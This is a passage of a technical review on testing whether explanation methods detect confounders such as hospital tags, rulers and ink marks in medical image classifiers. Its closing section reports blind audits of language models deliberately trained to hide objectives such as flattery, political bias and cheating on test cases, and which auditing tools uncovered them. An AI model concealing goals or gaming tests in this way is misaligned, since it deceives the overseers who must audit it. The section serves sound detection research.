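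| CCW-Net | The concept list covers what drives the output, and each vector contains only its own concept | A concept's vector also predicts other concepts or the hospital | No; flight, driving and birds |

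## Testing a method on confounders planted in medical images

No paper that introduced one of these methods checked it against a known effect on medical images. Planting a confounder in real scans or photographs makes this check possible, because the experimenter can then measure the confounder's effect. The images still keep all the accidental correlations of their archive.

### The procedure

1. Choose an artefact that has no bearing on the disease and that a program can add to any image, such as a hospital tag. Remove images that already contain it. Rane and colleagues left out 795 skin images because a real microscope lens was visible in them.
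2. Add the artefact to a share of the training images of one class, and repeat with several shares. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, used 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart.
3. Train one network on the unaltered images (the clean model) and one on each altered set (the affected models). Use several random starts, since two networks trained on the same images can differ. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained five networks for each condition.
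4. Add the artefact to new images and measure how the output changes. An affected model should respond and a clean one should not.
5. Run the explanation method on every model and compare its score for the artefact with the measured reliance. The score should be near zero for the clean model and rise as reliance rises.

A model doesn't necessarily rely on an artefact in its training images, so its reliance has to be measured. Reliance also doesn't grow in proportion to the insertion rate. Rane and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when the artefact disappears from the test images. The loss was 0.2 percentage points for the model trained with the artefact in 10% of melanomas, about 1.3 points at 40%, and 7.0 points at 90%.

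Those losses look small partly because accuracy is averaged over nine diagnoses with equal weight, and only the melanoma images differ between the two test sets. A 7-point loss in the average therefore means that the share of melanomas the model misses rises by roughly 60 percentage points.

Adebayo and colleagues use a more direct measure, the spurious score. With j for the class whose training images contained the artefact, it is

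SC = P[ class(x + artefact) = j | class(x) ≠ j ]

where class(x) is the class the model picks for image x. In words, it is the share of images that switch to class j when the experimenter adds the artefact, among those the model had put in another class. They counted a model as affected if the score was above 0.85 for one of their artefacts, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and every class. A model with a score of 0.4 belongs to neither group, so their results concern only very strong reliance and almost none.

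The spurious score counts changed decisions, whereas the causal concept effect is the average change in output. Suppose a two-class model outputs 0.1 for every image without a tag and 0.45 for the same images with one. At a threshold of 0.5, no decision changes, so the spurious score is 0, but the causal concept effect is 0.35. An experimenter who has the model and can insert the artefact may as well report both.

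### Hand radiographs, knee radiographs and dogs

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who does not know which artefact to look for. They trained networks to sort patients into five age groups using 12,282 hand radiographs, to grade arthritis on a scale of 0 to 4 using 5,778 knee radiographs, and to tell ten dog breeds apart. The artefacts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They added the artefact to every training image of one class, which was the pre-puberty class for the hand radiographs.

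The tests covered TCAV, four methods that produce heatmaps, and one method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. A heatmap gives every pixel a score for its importance to the output. All four heatmap methods start from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.

For the heatmaps, they used an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They compared three pairs of maps:

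- Known signal: the affected model's map for an image with the artefact, against an ideal map that marks only the artefact. A high value is good.
- Unknown signal: the affected model's map against the clean model's, both for an image without the artefact. A high value is bad, because an auditor who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm: the clean model's map against the affected model's, both for an image with the artefact. A high value is bad, because the clean model would look guilty. A variant compares the clean model's map with the ideal map.

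These are the values for the hand radiographs:

| Artefact and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, clean model against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
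| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When the model relied on the tag, every method highlighted it fairly well. But the clean model's maps also resembled the ideal map, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61, and reliance on the tag raised these by only 0.09 to 0.21. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the clean model (0.76) than for the affected one (0.71). The similarity index may explain some of this, since two mostly blank maps will look alike. Even so, an auditor who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the model uses it.

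The values for the unknown signal are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods had values between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, so the maps of the affected and clean models differed considerably even on ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the tag. This is plausible, because a map can look different without pointing to a cause, but the values are weak evidence for it. Two clean networks trained from different random starts might also produce quite different maps, and the published tables do not include that comparison. An auditor would have no clean model to compare with.

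The blur defeated the heatmaps even when the experimenters knew where to look. The known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.21.

TCAV did better when the artefact was among the concepts tested. A statistical test on its scores then detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also tested clinical regions, such as the wrist and the finger joints, which a radiologist had marked on 325 radiographs. When they compared only these clinical concepts, the test did not distinguish an affected model from a clean one. An auditor who doesn't think to test for a hospital tag would therefore see nothing unusual in the scores.

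Adebayo and colleagues also found no sign that TCAV wrongly flagged the tag in clean models. But they did not vary how strongly the tag was correlated with a class in the audit images. TCAV's false alarms on skin images and its wrong flagging of colour in Goyal and colleagues' bars seem to conflict with their result, but a strong correlation of this kind produces those errors. Their result is therefore reassuring only for an audit dataset in which the artefact is not strongly correlated with what the model does use.

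A common check on a ranking of training images by influence is whether the most influential ones belong to the same class as the test image. Affected models scored better on this check because the images with the tag all came from one class, so an auditor who relied on it would have been more confident in a faulty model.

They also briefly tried an automatic alternative that cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts. It put the tag in a separate segment in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

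### The study with 200 people

Similarity values do not show what a person would do with an explanation, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Chance decided whether the experimenters told a participant about possible artefacts. These are the median ratings:

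| What participants saw | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Affected model, not told | Affected model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the affected model with any kind of explanation. Their median rating was always 3, the middle of the scale. Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

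Heatmaps and TCAV scores still helped somewhat. Uninformed participants who saw either one rated the affected model one point lower than the clean one, while those who saw only predictions rated both a 4. These explanations made participants less sure of the affected model but didn't give them a reason to reject it. Participants who saw the ranked training images gave a 3 regardless of the model, which suggests that the images made them hesitant about good models too.

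The participants were judging dog breeds, and 99 of the 200 had limited or no familiarity with machine learning. A radiologist who sees a heatmap concentrated on a hospital tag would probably know at once that something is wrong. That advantage would be much smaller for a blur or anything else a heatmap cannot isolate.

### Varying the rate in chest X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues put their artefacts into every training image of a class, so they could not see whether explanations reflect a model's weaker reliance on an artefact. Sun and colleagues varied the rate at which the artefact appeared, using X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They added a hospital tag in a corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area that covered the lower part of the image. The test images contained the artefact at the same rate as the training images, so the classifiers' accuracy rose with the rate and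 was almost perfect at 100%.

They compared Attri-Net, a classifier that draws a map for each disease and predicts from those maps alone, with five explanation methods applied to an ordinary network. They measured confounder sensitivity, which is the share of the artefact's pixels that fall within the top 10% of the heatmap. They also measured the correlation between the explanations of an image with and without the artefact, which should be low if the artefact changed the prediction.

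Attri-Net and SHAP came closest to the ideal. SHAP hides patches of the image in different combinations and calculates how much each patch contributes to the output. It worked very well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines, probably because a patch can cover a small tag completely but not a set of long lines. Guided backpropagation had about the same sensitivity whether or not the training images had contained the artefact, so a high value was little evidence that they had.

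Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty models. This conflicts less than it may seem with the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, who tested neither method. Both groups got poor results from gradient-based heatmaps. Sun and colleagues also scored the maps on images that contained the artefact, and they knew which pixels belonged to it, so their test is closer to the known-signal comparison than to an audit by someone who does not know about the tag.

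Their sensitivity measure has two problems that anyone reusing it should fix. They calculated it only on images where the artefact changed the prediction, because those were the only images where they could be sure it mattered. They also say that an ideal method should score 0 for models trained without the artefact. But if adding the artefact changes such a model's prediction, a faithful explanation should mark it. False alarms need to be measured on images where the artefact had no effect on the prediction.

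The other problem is that the maximum score depends on the artefact's size. A random heatmap would score 0.1 on average, but no heatmap can score above 0.5 for an artefact that covers 20% of the image, because only half of the artefact fits into the top 10%. Scores for small tags and large dark areas are therefore not comparable.

### How ICON divides up the credit

ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, analyses all the concepts together, whereas probes and CAVs treat them one at a time. It starts with two tables that have one row per audit image. Table H contains the activations of one layer, and table C contains the concept labels and the diagnosis. The first step is partial least squares, which finds weights u and v of length 1 that maximise

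Cov(Hu, Cv)

This gives one combination of hidden units and one combination of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. ICON subtracts each combination from its own table and repeats the search on what remains. It stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

A combination of concepts might be mostly darkness with some ruler, so ICON still has to divide the credit between them. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights in v, then predicts the combination of hidden units from the top concept alone, adds the next concept, and so on down the list. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the concepts above it. Adding up a concept's credit over all the combinations gives its share of the layer's variance, and ICON reports whatever no concept explains as an unexplained share.

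The earlier ruler example, in which the model responds only to darkness, shows what this achieves. Suppose half of the lesions have a ruler. Applied to the model's score, with the diagnosis left out for simplicity, ICON gives these results:

| Concepts supplied | Darkness | Ruler | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness and ruler, labels correct | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Darkness and ruler, 10% of darkness labels wrong | 64% | 6% | 30% |
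| Ruler only | not supplied | 36% | 64% |

The false alarm disappears with correct labels and shrinks to 6% with noisy ones. If nobody labelled darkness, the method attributes 36% to the ruler, as a simple correlation would, and the only warning is the large unexplained share.

The rule that protects against false alarms can also hide a weaker shortcut. Suppose the model also responds to rulers, but half as strongly as to darkness. If rulers and darkness were independent, the ruler would account for 20% of the variance in the score. But because they are correlated and darkness ranks first, ICON gives darkness 91% and the ruler 9%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no method can divide shared variance uniquely, and they chose this rule to get a screening tool with few false alarms. An auditor who worries more about missing a shortcut than about a wasted follow-up might prefer a different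 rule.

### ICON's results on simulated and skin images

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes, where they could intervene on the rules. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images, and 60 of the others were correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 of the concepts and 500 images. A concept's reference effect was the share of a layer's variance that changing the concept produced. An error of 0 meant a method recovered these shares exactly, and 1 meant complete disagreement.

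The seven baselines were the linear probe, two versions of the CAV score, and four standard measures from regression. In the two hidden layers tested, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best baseline in each. For irrelevant concepts, the probe's scores rose by a factor of 8 to 12 as their correlation with a relevant concept went from 0 to 0.6, while ICON's rose by a factor of 1.2 at most. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images. The closest baseline was partial R², the drop in explained variance when one leaves a concept out of a regression. It needed about 5,000 images to match ICON in the last hidden layer.

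At the model's output, however, partial R² was slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15 for ICON. The causal concept effect measures changes in the output, so an auditor who only wants to know what affects the score could use ordinary regression. ICON is more useful for following a concept through the network, although its error of 0.34 in the earlier hidden layer means that it assigned about a third of the credit to the wrong concepts. The comparison with probes and CAVs also somewhat overstates ICON's advantage, because their scores are not shares of variance and part of their error comes from the difference in scale. The simulation never contained two correlated concepts that both affected the images, which is the case where ICON's rule can hide a shortcut.

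On skin images, they trained ten models with the microscope lens planted in 0 to 90% of the melanomas and audited them all on the same test images. ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43%, as it should. The score leaves out the unexplained share of the output's variance, which was about 55% for the clean model and 42% for the model trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas. In the hidden layers, the unexplained share was 80% or more.

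In the audits of the clean model, the probe's score for the lens rose to 12% as the lens became more closely correlated with melanoma. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers on all nine datasets, while the two CAV scores stayed high throughout. Rane and colleagues also tested a printed timestamp that no network had seen in training. They inserted it into more and more of the images that contained the lens, and audited a model that relied on the lens. ICON's score for the timestamp again stayed below 1%, while one CAV score stayed at about 9% and the other varied between 0.5% and 11%.

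Holding the model fixed and changing only the audit dataset is a good design, because any change in the score must then come from the audit data. Anyone with a clean model can repeat the test for a different method without training another network.

The test assumes that the clean model's true response to the lens is zero, because the model never saw a lens in training. This is reasonable, but a network can respond to something unfamiliar, for example because a black ring hides part of the lesion. Adding the lens to images and measuring the change in the clean model's output would show whether the assumption holds.

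The test also favoured ICON, because the list of concepts included both the lens, with perfect labels, and the diagnosis, which could account for the lens's correlation with melanoma. If the lens had accompanied dark lesions and nobody had labelled darkness, the ruler example suggests that ICON would have attributed some of the effect of darkness to the lens. Rane and colleagues recommend running a targeted test on any concept that ICON ranks highly, as they did in their brain-scan audits.

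### From planted to natural confounders

A planted artefact is usually a single visible object in a known place, and whether an image contains it depends only on the label and chance. Natural confounders can differ in both respects. A scanner changes the texture of the whole image, and a clinician's decision to use a ruler depends on what the lesion looks like. A method that passes a test on planted hospital tags may therefore not work on natural confounders.

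The blur is the clearest reason for doubt, since neither heatmaps nor TCAV detected it even when Adebayo and colleagues told them what to test for. One might hope that networks, too, have trouble with diffuse features and seldom rely on them. Delzer and Bender provide evidence against this. They trained networks on small datasets in which 98% of one class had a confounder and 98% of the other class did not. They then tested each network on four groups of images, one for each combination of class and confounder:

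| Task | Confounder | Average accuracy over the groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a synthetic square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of an added watermark | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in tissue images | Colour cast of the hospital | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair | Sex of the person | 72.7% | 38.2% |

The network relied on the colour cast, which covers the whole image, almost as completely as it did on the watermark. A diffuse confounder can therefore be easy for a network to learn but hard for an explanation to show. Sex, which a network has to infer from many facial features, did less damage. Planted tags are probably more like the watermark, so experiments with them test methods on shortcuts that a network learns thoroughly.

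Delzer and Bender mainly studied how to correct such models, and several of their correction methods need labels showing which images contain the confounder. They tried to obtain these labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can recognise each group as a strategy. It produced usable labels for only five of their nine datasets. Some of these five needed extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the confounder could have managed it.

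SpRAy failed on one of two datasets with the planted watermark but succeeded on a natural confounder, the size of ovarian follicles. Whether a confounder is planted or natural therefore does not fully determine whether a method works. How the confounder is distributed across the classes also seems to matter.

RR-ClArC, one of Delzer and Bender's correction methods, retrains a network to be less sensitive to a confounder's CAV. On the tissue images in the table, it raised the average accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3%. Delzer and Bender also made a version in which one class came equally from both hospitals and 98% of the other class came from a single hospital. RR-ClArC did not improve the average accuracy on that version, which went from 75.4% to 75.1%. The hospitals and colours were the same in both versions, so a method's success on one distribution is weak evidence that it will work on another.

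The version that failed may have had a CAV that pointed in the wrong direction, or its settings may have been poorly chosen. Delzer and Bender chose settings on validation sets with only two images from each of the rarest groups, so accuracy on each of those groups could only be 0, 50 or 100%. An experimenter who plants a confounder should put enough images of the rare combinations into the validation and test sets, even if the training set has few.

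Several designs bring the test closer to a real audit. In one, Delzer and Bender selected the tissue images from two hospitals so that hospital and diagnosis had the correlation they wanted, without adding anything to the images. The confounder is then as diffuse as it is in practice, but the experimenter still controls its strength. However, the experimenter can no longer insert the confounder into new images to measure its effect. A balanced test set (here, 1,700 images per group) shows that the network relies on something that differs between the hospitals, but that could include more than colour.

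Planted confounders can also be made less artificial. The watermark in the smiling-face images was present in every picture and varied in opacity, so its influence was a matter of degree. Blurring or brightening the whole image would plant a confounder that has no convenient location. The timestamp test adds a second artefact that tends to appear with the first, as bystander concepts do with confounders in hospital data.

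None of these experiments made the insertion depend on a sign of the disease, which is the most important gap to close. An experimenter could paste rulers beside 80% of dark lesions and 20% of light ones, whatever the diagnosis. Pasting or removing a ruler would still reveal its true effect, which would serve as the reference. The auditor would run the method twice, once with darkness on the concept list and once without. If the ruler's score changes greatly between the two runs, the method depends on a complete list, which no hospital can guarantee. The experimenter could also withhold the artefact's name from the people who judge the explanations, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

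Some natural confounders cannot be planted at all. In Delzer and Bender's follicle dataset, 83% of the dormant follicles are small and 80% of the growing ones are large, because follicles get larger as they grow. The correct sign of growth is the number of cell layers around the follicle. Enlarging the picture of a small follicle would also enlarge its cells, and adding cells to fill the space would change the number of layers, which the network is supposed to use.

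## Searching for confounders nobody has named

An experimenter who plants a hospital tag in the images can add it to the concept list, but in an audit of a finished model, nobody may have thought of the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues gave TCAV only clinical concepts, its scores did not distinguish networks that relied heavily on an artefact from clean ones.

More images would not have helped, because a method that scores listed concepts has no labels for any other feature. The method attributes an unlisted feature's influence either to a listed concept that often occurs with it or to an unexplained remainder.

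Auditors need ways to find candidate confounders they don't already suspect. They can screen thousands of words, look for images or hidden units that stand out, or ask experts to describe what they see. They still have to test any candidates they find this way.

### Screening 20,000 words

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, audit models that take images and text and produce text. Such a model acts as a classifier when asked whether a lesion in a photograph is benign or malignant. Auditors can often download these models' weights but not their training data, so they can't check which features went with which diagnosis in that data. The paper's method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), needs only the weights, a list of words and a few hundred unlabelled images, called the probe set.

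1. Label the images automatically. CLIP, a pair of networks that places matching images and captions close together, compares every image with every word. The similarity between an image and a word serves as the concept label, so nobody has to annotate anything.
2. Find a direction for each word. The auditor runs the model on each image and records one layer's activations at the end of the prompt. A regression then predicts the word's labels from the activations. With A for the table of activations and y for the labels, it finds the weights w that minimise ‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖². The second term keeps the weights small, which is necessary because there are more activations than images. Scaling w to length 1 gives the concept vector v.
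3. Measure the model's sensitivity. With S for the log-probability of the answer "malignant", averaged over the pieces of the word, the score is ψ = average over images of ∇S(a) · v. This is the directional derivative from TCAV, but VCR keeps its size as well as its sign.
4. Repeat everything on bootstrap samples, which are sets of images drawn at random from the probe set with replacement. A t-test checks whether a word's average score differs from zero. Because thousands of words would produce many chance findings, a Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of words. For 20,000 words, the threshold is 0.0000025.

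The vocabulary consists of the 20,000 most common English words plus a list of dermatology terms. Expanding it from 500 words to 20,000 added only 8 seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, because most of the time goes into loading the model and running it on the images.

If the labels are accurate, the regression in step 2 can avoid TCAV's error in the ruler example, because it predicts "ruler" from the ruler unit alone.

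But a model that ignores rulers may not keep a unit that detects them. Rane and colleagues found that the later layers of their clean network filtered out the artefact, and VCR's synthetic tests and chest X-ray audit use the final layer. If only the darkness unit remains, the regression can only predict "ruler" from darkness, which works moderately well because 80% of lesions with rulers are dark. After v is scaled to length 1, "ruler" and "dark" point in the same direction and get the same score. An auditor can guard against this by checking how well the regression predicts each word's labels on new images and by trying earlier layers.

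The significance test is also too lenient. The spread of a score across bootstrap samples already approximates its standard error, but the t-test divides that spread by the square root of the number of repeats. An auditor can therefore make almost any word significant by repeating the analysis more often on the same images. With 25 repeats and 10,000 words, as in the chest X-ray audit, a score only about 1.2 standard errors from zero would be significant even after the correction. Roughly a quarter of words with no effect would score at least that far from zero by chance. Using the spread itself as the standard error would raise the threshold to about 4.6 standard errors.

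### Synthetic images and changed correlations

Janizek and colleagues first tested VCR on simple drawings with eight pairs of known, opposite features, such as red and green or square and circle. They fine-tuned the model OpenFlamingo-4B to label the drawings "positive" or "negative", and varied the correlation between a feature and the label in the training images across five values from −1 to 1. The reference effect was how much a feature's presence changed the probability of "positive", measured on test images that contained every combination of features equally often.

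Across 800 comparisons, VCR's score had a correlation of 0.53 with the reference effect, which is clearly better than chance but accounts for only about 28% of the variation. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. For the other two, left/right and top/bottom, the scores had no significant positive correlation with the reference effect. A heatmap would be a better choice for a shortcut that depends on position.

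The researchers also had to change some of the names. The words they expected for empty, filled, striped and solid shapes were not significant, so they used "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" from the top of the list instead. This was easy because they had drawn the pictures. An auditor who found "cube" on a list of skin concepts might not guess that it stood for a plain surface.

The next test used the six pairs on which VCR had worked, but changed the correlations between the training images and the probe images used for the audit. One feature predicted "positive" perfectly in both sets. The other appeared in 10% of the positive training images and 90% of the negative ones, but in 80% of the positive probe images and 20% of the negative ones. A model that learned from the training images should therefore treat the second feature as a sign of "negative", even though it is more common in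 positive probe images.

VCR gave this feature a negative score in 92% of 60 runs, while a baseline that correlated CLIP's labels with the model's outputs did so in 18%. On data where the correlations had not changed, the baseline had matched the true effects slightly better than VCR, so an audit on that data would not have exposed the baseline's failure.

This is good evidence that VCR can recover the direction of an effect when the audit data suggest the opposite direction. The experiment does not show how often VCR wrongly reports a feature that the model ignores. The second feature was useful in training, so the model was likely to encode it in its activations. A test for false alarms would need a planted feature that is unrelated to the label in training but strongly correlated with it in the probe set.

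### From "tattoo" to surgical ink

The medical audit began with an unexplained result from earlier work. GPT-4o classified skin lesions about equally well on light and dark skin, but when the prompt included worked examples, it improved on dark skin and got worse on light skin. VCR needs gradients, which OpenAI does not provide, so Janizek and colleagues looked for a model with open weights that behaved the same way and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct.

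In separate VCR runs for light and dark skin, with and without examples in the prompt, "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) or both raised the predicted probability of malignancy in every setting except light skin with examples. The photographs that best matched these words showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding.

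This prediction was tested by adding four purple dots to generated pictures of skin. The dots affected the output in the three predicted settings but not in the fourth. A model's reliance on a shortcut can therefore depend on the prompt and on the patient's skin, so the results of an audit with one prompt may not hold for another.

For OpenFlamingo-4B, "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the predicted probability of malignancy. The matching photographs mostly showed faces, necks and scalps. Generated pictures of faces and scalps got lower predictions than pictures of plain skin, but this is weaker evidence than the dots provide, because changing the background alters almost the whole picture and many other differences could be responsible. Janizek and colleagues describe the result as a lower prediction for identical lesions, although the generated skin contained no lesions. They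 tested the backgrounds only on light skin.

All three sets of edits came out as predicted, so they refuted none of the hypotheses, although the photographs had already shown that several of the words were misleading. Three successes with words chosen from the list of significant words are not enough to estimate how many of the others are false alarms. Testing a random sample of the listed words with edits would give an estimate, and testing some low-ranked words would show what the screen misses.

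On 400 chest X-rays, one of the top words for "abnormal" was "wiring", and the matching images contained pacemaker wires, ECG leads and other devices. This suggests that the model treats signs of medical care as signs of illness, but nobody added or removed wires to check. Sicker patients also have more devices, so "wiring" could partly reflect the disease itself.

Other lists are harder to interpret. When a larger OpenFlamingo model distinguished fish from golf balls, the top 25 words for fish included "carp" and "freshwater", but also "syndicate", "marrow" and "Syrian". Such a list helps an auditor find a shortcut only if someone can recognise the shortcut from the words.

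### Auditing from outputs alone

MONET is an image-and-text model like CLIP, but trained on dermatology images and medical texts. An auditor can use it to label photographs with concepts and then look for concepts that correlate with the audited model's outputs or errors. To investigate errors, the auditor groups similar images, finds groups with low accuracy, and compares each with a similar group on which the audited model does well. Concepts that differ between the two groups are candidate explanations for the errors.

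None of this requires the model's weights, but correlating with the output can produce the same kind of false alarm as using a probe. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model that ignores a marker in the corner of the X-ray. At a hospital where the marker is common among pneumonia patients, the audit would still report it as a shortcut.

The 18% in the synthetic test comes from a simple correlation with the output, so it does not measure the full MONET audit. Looking at the model's errors instead avoids some false alarms, because a marker the model ignores won't necessarily be more common among its errors. It still could be if the hospital with the marker also has blurrier X-rays. The auditor also needs reliable diagnoses to know which predictions are wrong.

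An auditor who can only send inputs to a model and receive outputs through an API cannot calculate gradients or read activations, so correlation may be the only practical way to screen thousands of concepts. The auditor can still test the flagged concepts by submitting edited images, to catch false alarms before they reach the report. Ink dots are easy to add to an image, but a diffuse feature may be too hard to edit, leaving the auditor with only the correlation.

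Another option is to examine an open model that behaves similarly, as Janizek and colleagues did. But two models can show the same gap between skin types for different reasons, so what they learned about OpenFlamingo is only a hypothesis about GPT-4o. Adding purple dots to images sent to GPT-4o would test that hypothesis without access to the weights.

### Outliers in explanations and activations

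A word list cannot contain a shortcut that has no common name, such as the texture produced by one brand of scanner. Reveal2Revise instead starts from a model's behaviour to find a bias, then builds a representation of it, retrains the model to stop relying on it, and evaluates the new model. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reviews and extends this approach.

An auditor can begin the search with images or with the network's internal features. To search from images, the auditor calculates an explanation for every image and looks for explanations unlike the rest. For example, most explanations for benign moles might highlight the mole, while a small group highlights a band-aid beside it. To search from features, the auditor looks for hidden units, or directions in the activations, that are unlike the others and inspects the images that activate them most.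 Developers and medical experts then decide whether what they see is a legitimate sign or an artefact.

Band-aids are a well-known confounder in skin lesion images because they appear mostly with benign lesions. A model can learn to treat them as evidence that a lesion is harmless, which could be fatal for a patient who has a band-aid next to a melanoma.

The first search may turn up only a few examples. To find more, Pahde and colleagues train a CAV on these images and calculate a bias score for every other image x:

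s(x) = h · a(x)

Here h is the CAV and a(x) is the layer's activations. An annotator checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, retrains the CAV and repeats the process. If the first band-aid images all show pale skin, the CAV will also give high scores to images of pale skin without band-aids. The annotator labels these images as free of band-aids, and the next CAV depends less on skin colour. A heatmap of the bias score can then show where the artefact is in each image.

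Like a probe, the bias score doesn't show that the model uses the artefact. Pahde and colleagues also offer a relevance-based score, which estimates how much the activations contribute to a particular class. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it still has the weaknesses of the attribution method that produces it.

They applied the framework to skin images, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and ECG recordings, with both planted and natural artefacts, and report that they found and reduced the biases in three types of network. This range is encouraging because it extends beyond images. They also say that the framework needs no prior knowledge of the shortcut. Delzer and Bender's trouble with SpRAy, which also searches through heatmaps, is a reason for caution about that claim.

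Searching for outliers can miss confounders that appear in most images. A band-aid in 5% of benign images stands out, but a colour cast in 95% of them looks normal. The strongest shortcuts may therefore be the hardest to notice. Comparing images between hospitals could help, because a feature that is universal at one hospital may be rare at another.

Pahde and colleagues point out that when a method splits activations into components automatically, someone still has to inspect the components, and there may be no component that corresponds to the artefact. Colour patterns that indicate disease can also be mixed up with natural variation in skin tone, so even a careful inspector may be unable to separate the two.

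### Experts and generated images

Experts who are shown pictures may recognise a pattern that is not in a word list. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes training an image generator called StylEx to find separate visual attributes that influence a classifier and to show each of them stronger or weaker. A panel of technical, medical and social experts then discussed every attribute and what might explain it.

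They used this approach on photographs of the outer eye, images of the retina, and chest X-rays, with classifiers for characteristics such as sex, race and high blood pressure. The panel identified associations that technical or clinical experts would probably have missed on their own. A doctor knows what disease looks like but may miss a confounder that someone else might recognise, such as one group of patients wearing make-up more often or sitting differently in front of the camera.

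*Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of such systems, notes that this system was not designed to infer causality. An attribute that changes the classifier's output may have nothing to do with the patient's health. If the generator changes several things at once, the experts may name the most familiar one. Their descriptions, like the words from VCR, are best treated as candidates.

### Blind audits of language models

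It is hard to know whether any of these searches would find an unknown confounder, because the people who test them usually know what the confounder is. A blind audit avoids this by having one person plant something in a model and another look for it without being told what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that a blind search can succeed, but four attempts give only a rough estimate of how often, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%.

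People cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses a language model as the investigator. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them then received either weaker or stronger training not to reveal the behaviour.

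The investigator could always chat with a model and usually had one other tool. It gave up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The investigator made 16 attempts per model and tool.

Some tools required only control over the text. The investigator could write the beginning of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or let it continue a plain text. Other tools read or changed the model's activations, which requires the weights. These are some of the overall success rates:

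| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Control over the text, investigator writes the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Control over the text, second model generates many inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Access to the weights did not always help. In models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference in models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. In models given the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

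Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. It never tried the plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In one case, the activations pointed clearly to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed that the model was cheating on test cases. Weak evidence also did harm, because when the investigator read the ready-made summaries, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions as when it had chat alone.

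In some cases, though, the right hint made the investigator far more successful. One type of model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with features from the activations, and 15 with automatically generated answer beginnings. Another type gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, as in its training data, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

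None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, so the benchmark cannot show how much that would help. The invented users suggest it could help a lot. An auditor who has a medical model's training images can label them automatically and check which features occur with each diagnosis. This would show which shortcuts the model could have learned, but would not prove that it uses any of them.

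### A blind audit for image classifiers

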